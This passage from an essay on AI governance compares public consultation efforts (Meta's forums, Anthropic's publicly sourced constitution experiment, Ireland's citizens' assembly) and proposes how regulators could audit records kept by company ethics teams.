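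Participants in such forums have time to think, and a well-chosen sample represents people who would never answer a public consultation. But Meta chose the topics and promised only to take the results into account. It is hard to identify a product that Meta changed because of the forums. A few months after the second forum, it released its romantic companions over the objections of its child safety staff.

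Anthropic came closer to putting the public's answers into a product. It trains its models partly with a "constitution", a written set of principles. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked about 1,000 American adults what principles an AI system should follow. The participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes on one another's. The researchers turned the statements with broad support into a constitution. About half of its ideas matched those in the constitution Anthropic's staff had written, but it put more weight on objectivity and on making the model accessible to people with disabilities.

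The researchers then trained one small model on each constitution and compared them. The two did about equally well at language and mathematics, and people found them equally helpful and harmless. On a test of social stereotypes, the model with the public's constitution showed less bias in all nine categories. So public input did not make the model worse, which companies might reasonably have feared.

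The participants decided less than this may suggest. Anthropic's staff and their partners chose the question, screened out people who knew nothing about AI, removed some statements and rewrote others to suit the training method. They also left out statements that split the participants, though the argument from legitimacy is strongest when people disagree deeply. Anthropic did not release the experimental model, but it later added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution of its Claude 3 models, which millions of people used. That is a small change to a product, but it is more than most consultations can show.

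Ireland gave a similar exercise much more influence. In 2017 an assembly of 99 citizens recommended that the country legalise abortion. Parliament considered the proposal and put the constitutional question to a referendum, which passed in 2018 with 66% of the vote. The assembly could not change the law, but it reported to people who could, and politicians who ignored it would have had to explain why in public. A company could imitate part of this by letting outsiders choose the subject and promising to answer each recommendation by a set date. But without a parliament or a court to enforce the promise, the company could stop whenever the answers became expensive.

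### What a regulator needs from an ethics team

A law can require a company to protect children, but someone still has to notice when a new feature lets strangers message them. Large companies run thousands of A/B tests a year, more than any regulator could follow. Someone also has to turn a phrase such as "high level of privacy" into a default setting that engineers can build and test. If nobody inside the company understands the rule's purpose, the company's lawyers will probably look for the interpretation that is least expensive to comply with.

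Ali and colleagues argue that regulation could also help ethics staff by protecting them and giving executives a reason to make ethics a priority. Legal duties might help even before they take effect. Deng and colleagues recommend that policymakers use the expectation of new rules to get companies to build up their responsible AI staff. They also want rules that companies can carry out, with compliance judged more on substance than on procedure.

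One way to do that would be to make a company record each serious harm its ethics staff report, the mitigation they propose, and what the product team decides and why. An inspector could then read a sample of these records, chosen without warning. At Facebook in 2020, an inspector would have found the summary in which the team said that its stronger change had cut harmful posts but also "sessions". The inspector could start from harms the ethics staff had already found, even if those staff had no veto. The regulator could ask the company to justify the trade-off, and a legislature could decide that some harms are unacceptable whatever the gain in sessions.

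An obvious way for companies to get round this would be to tell staff to write less down. So the law would also need to require companies to look for certain harms, and it would need to protect employees who say they were told not to look. It would have to leave ethics staff some time for problems no statute covers, since legal compliance already crowds out other work for some of them. Someone at the regulator would also have to read the records and be able to order a change. If companies learn that nobody does, product teams will soon treat the records as another form to fill in the day before launch.
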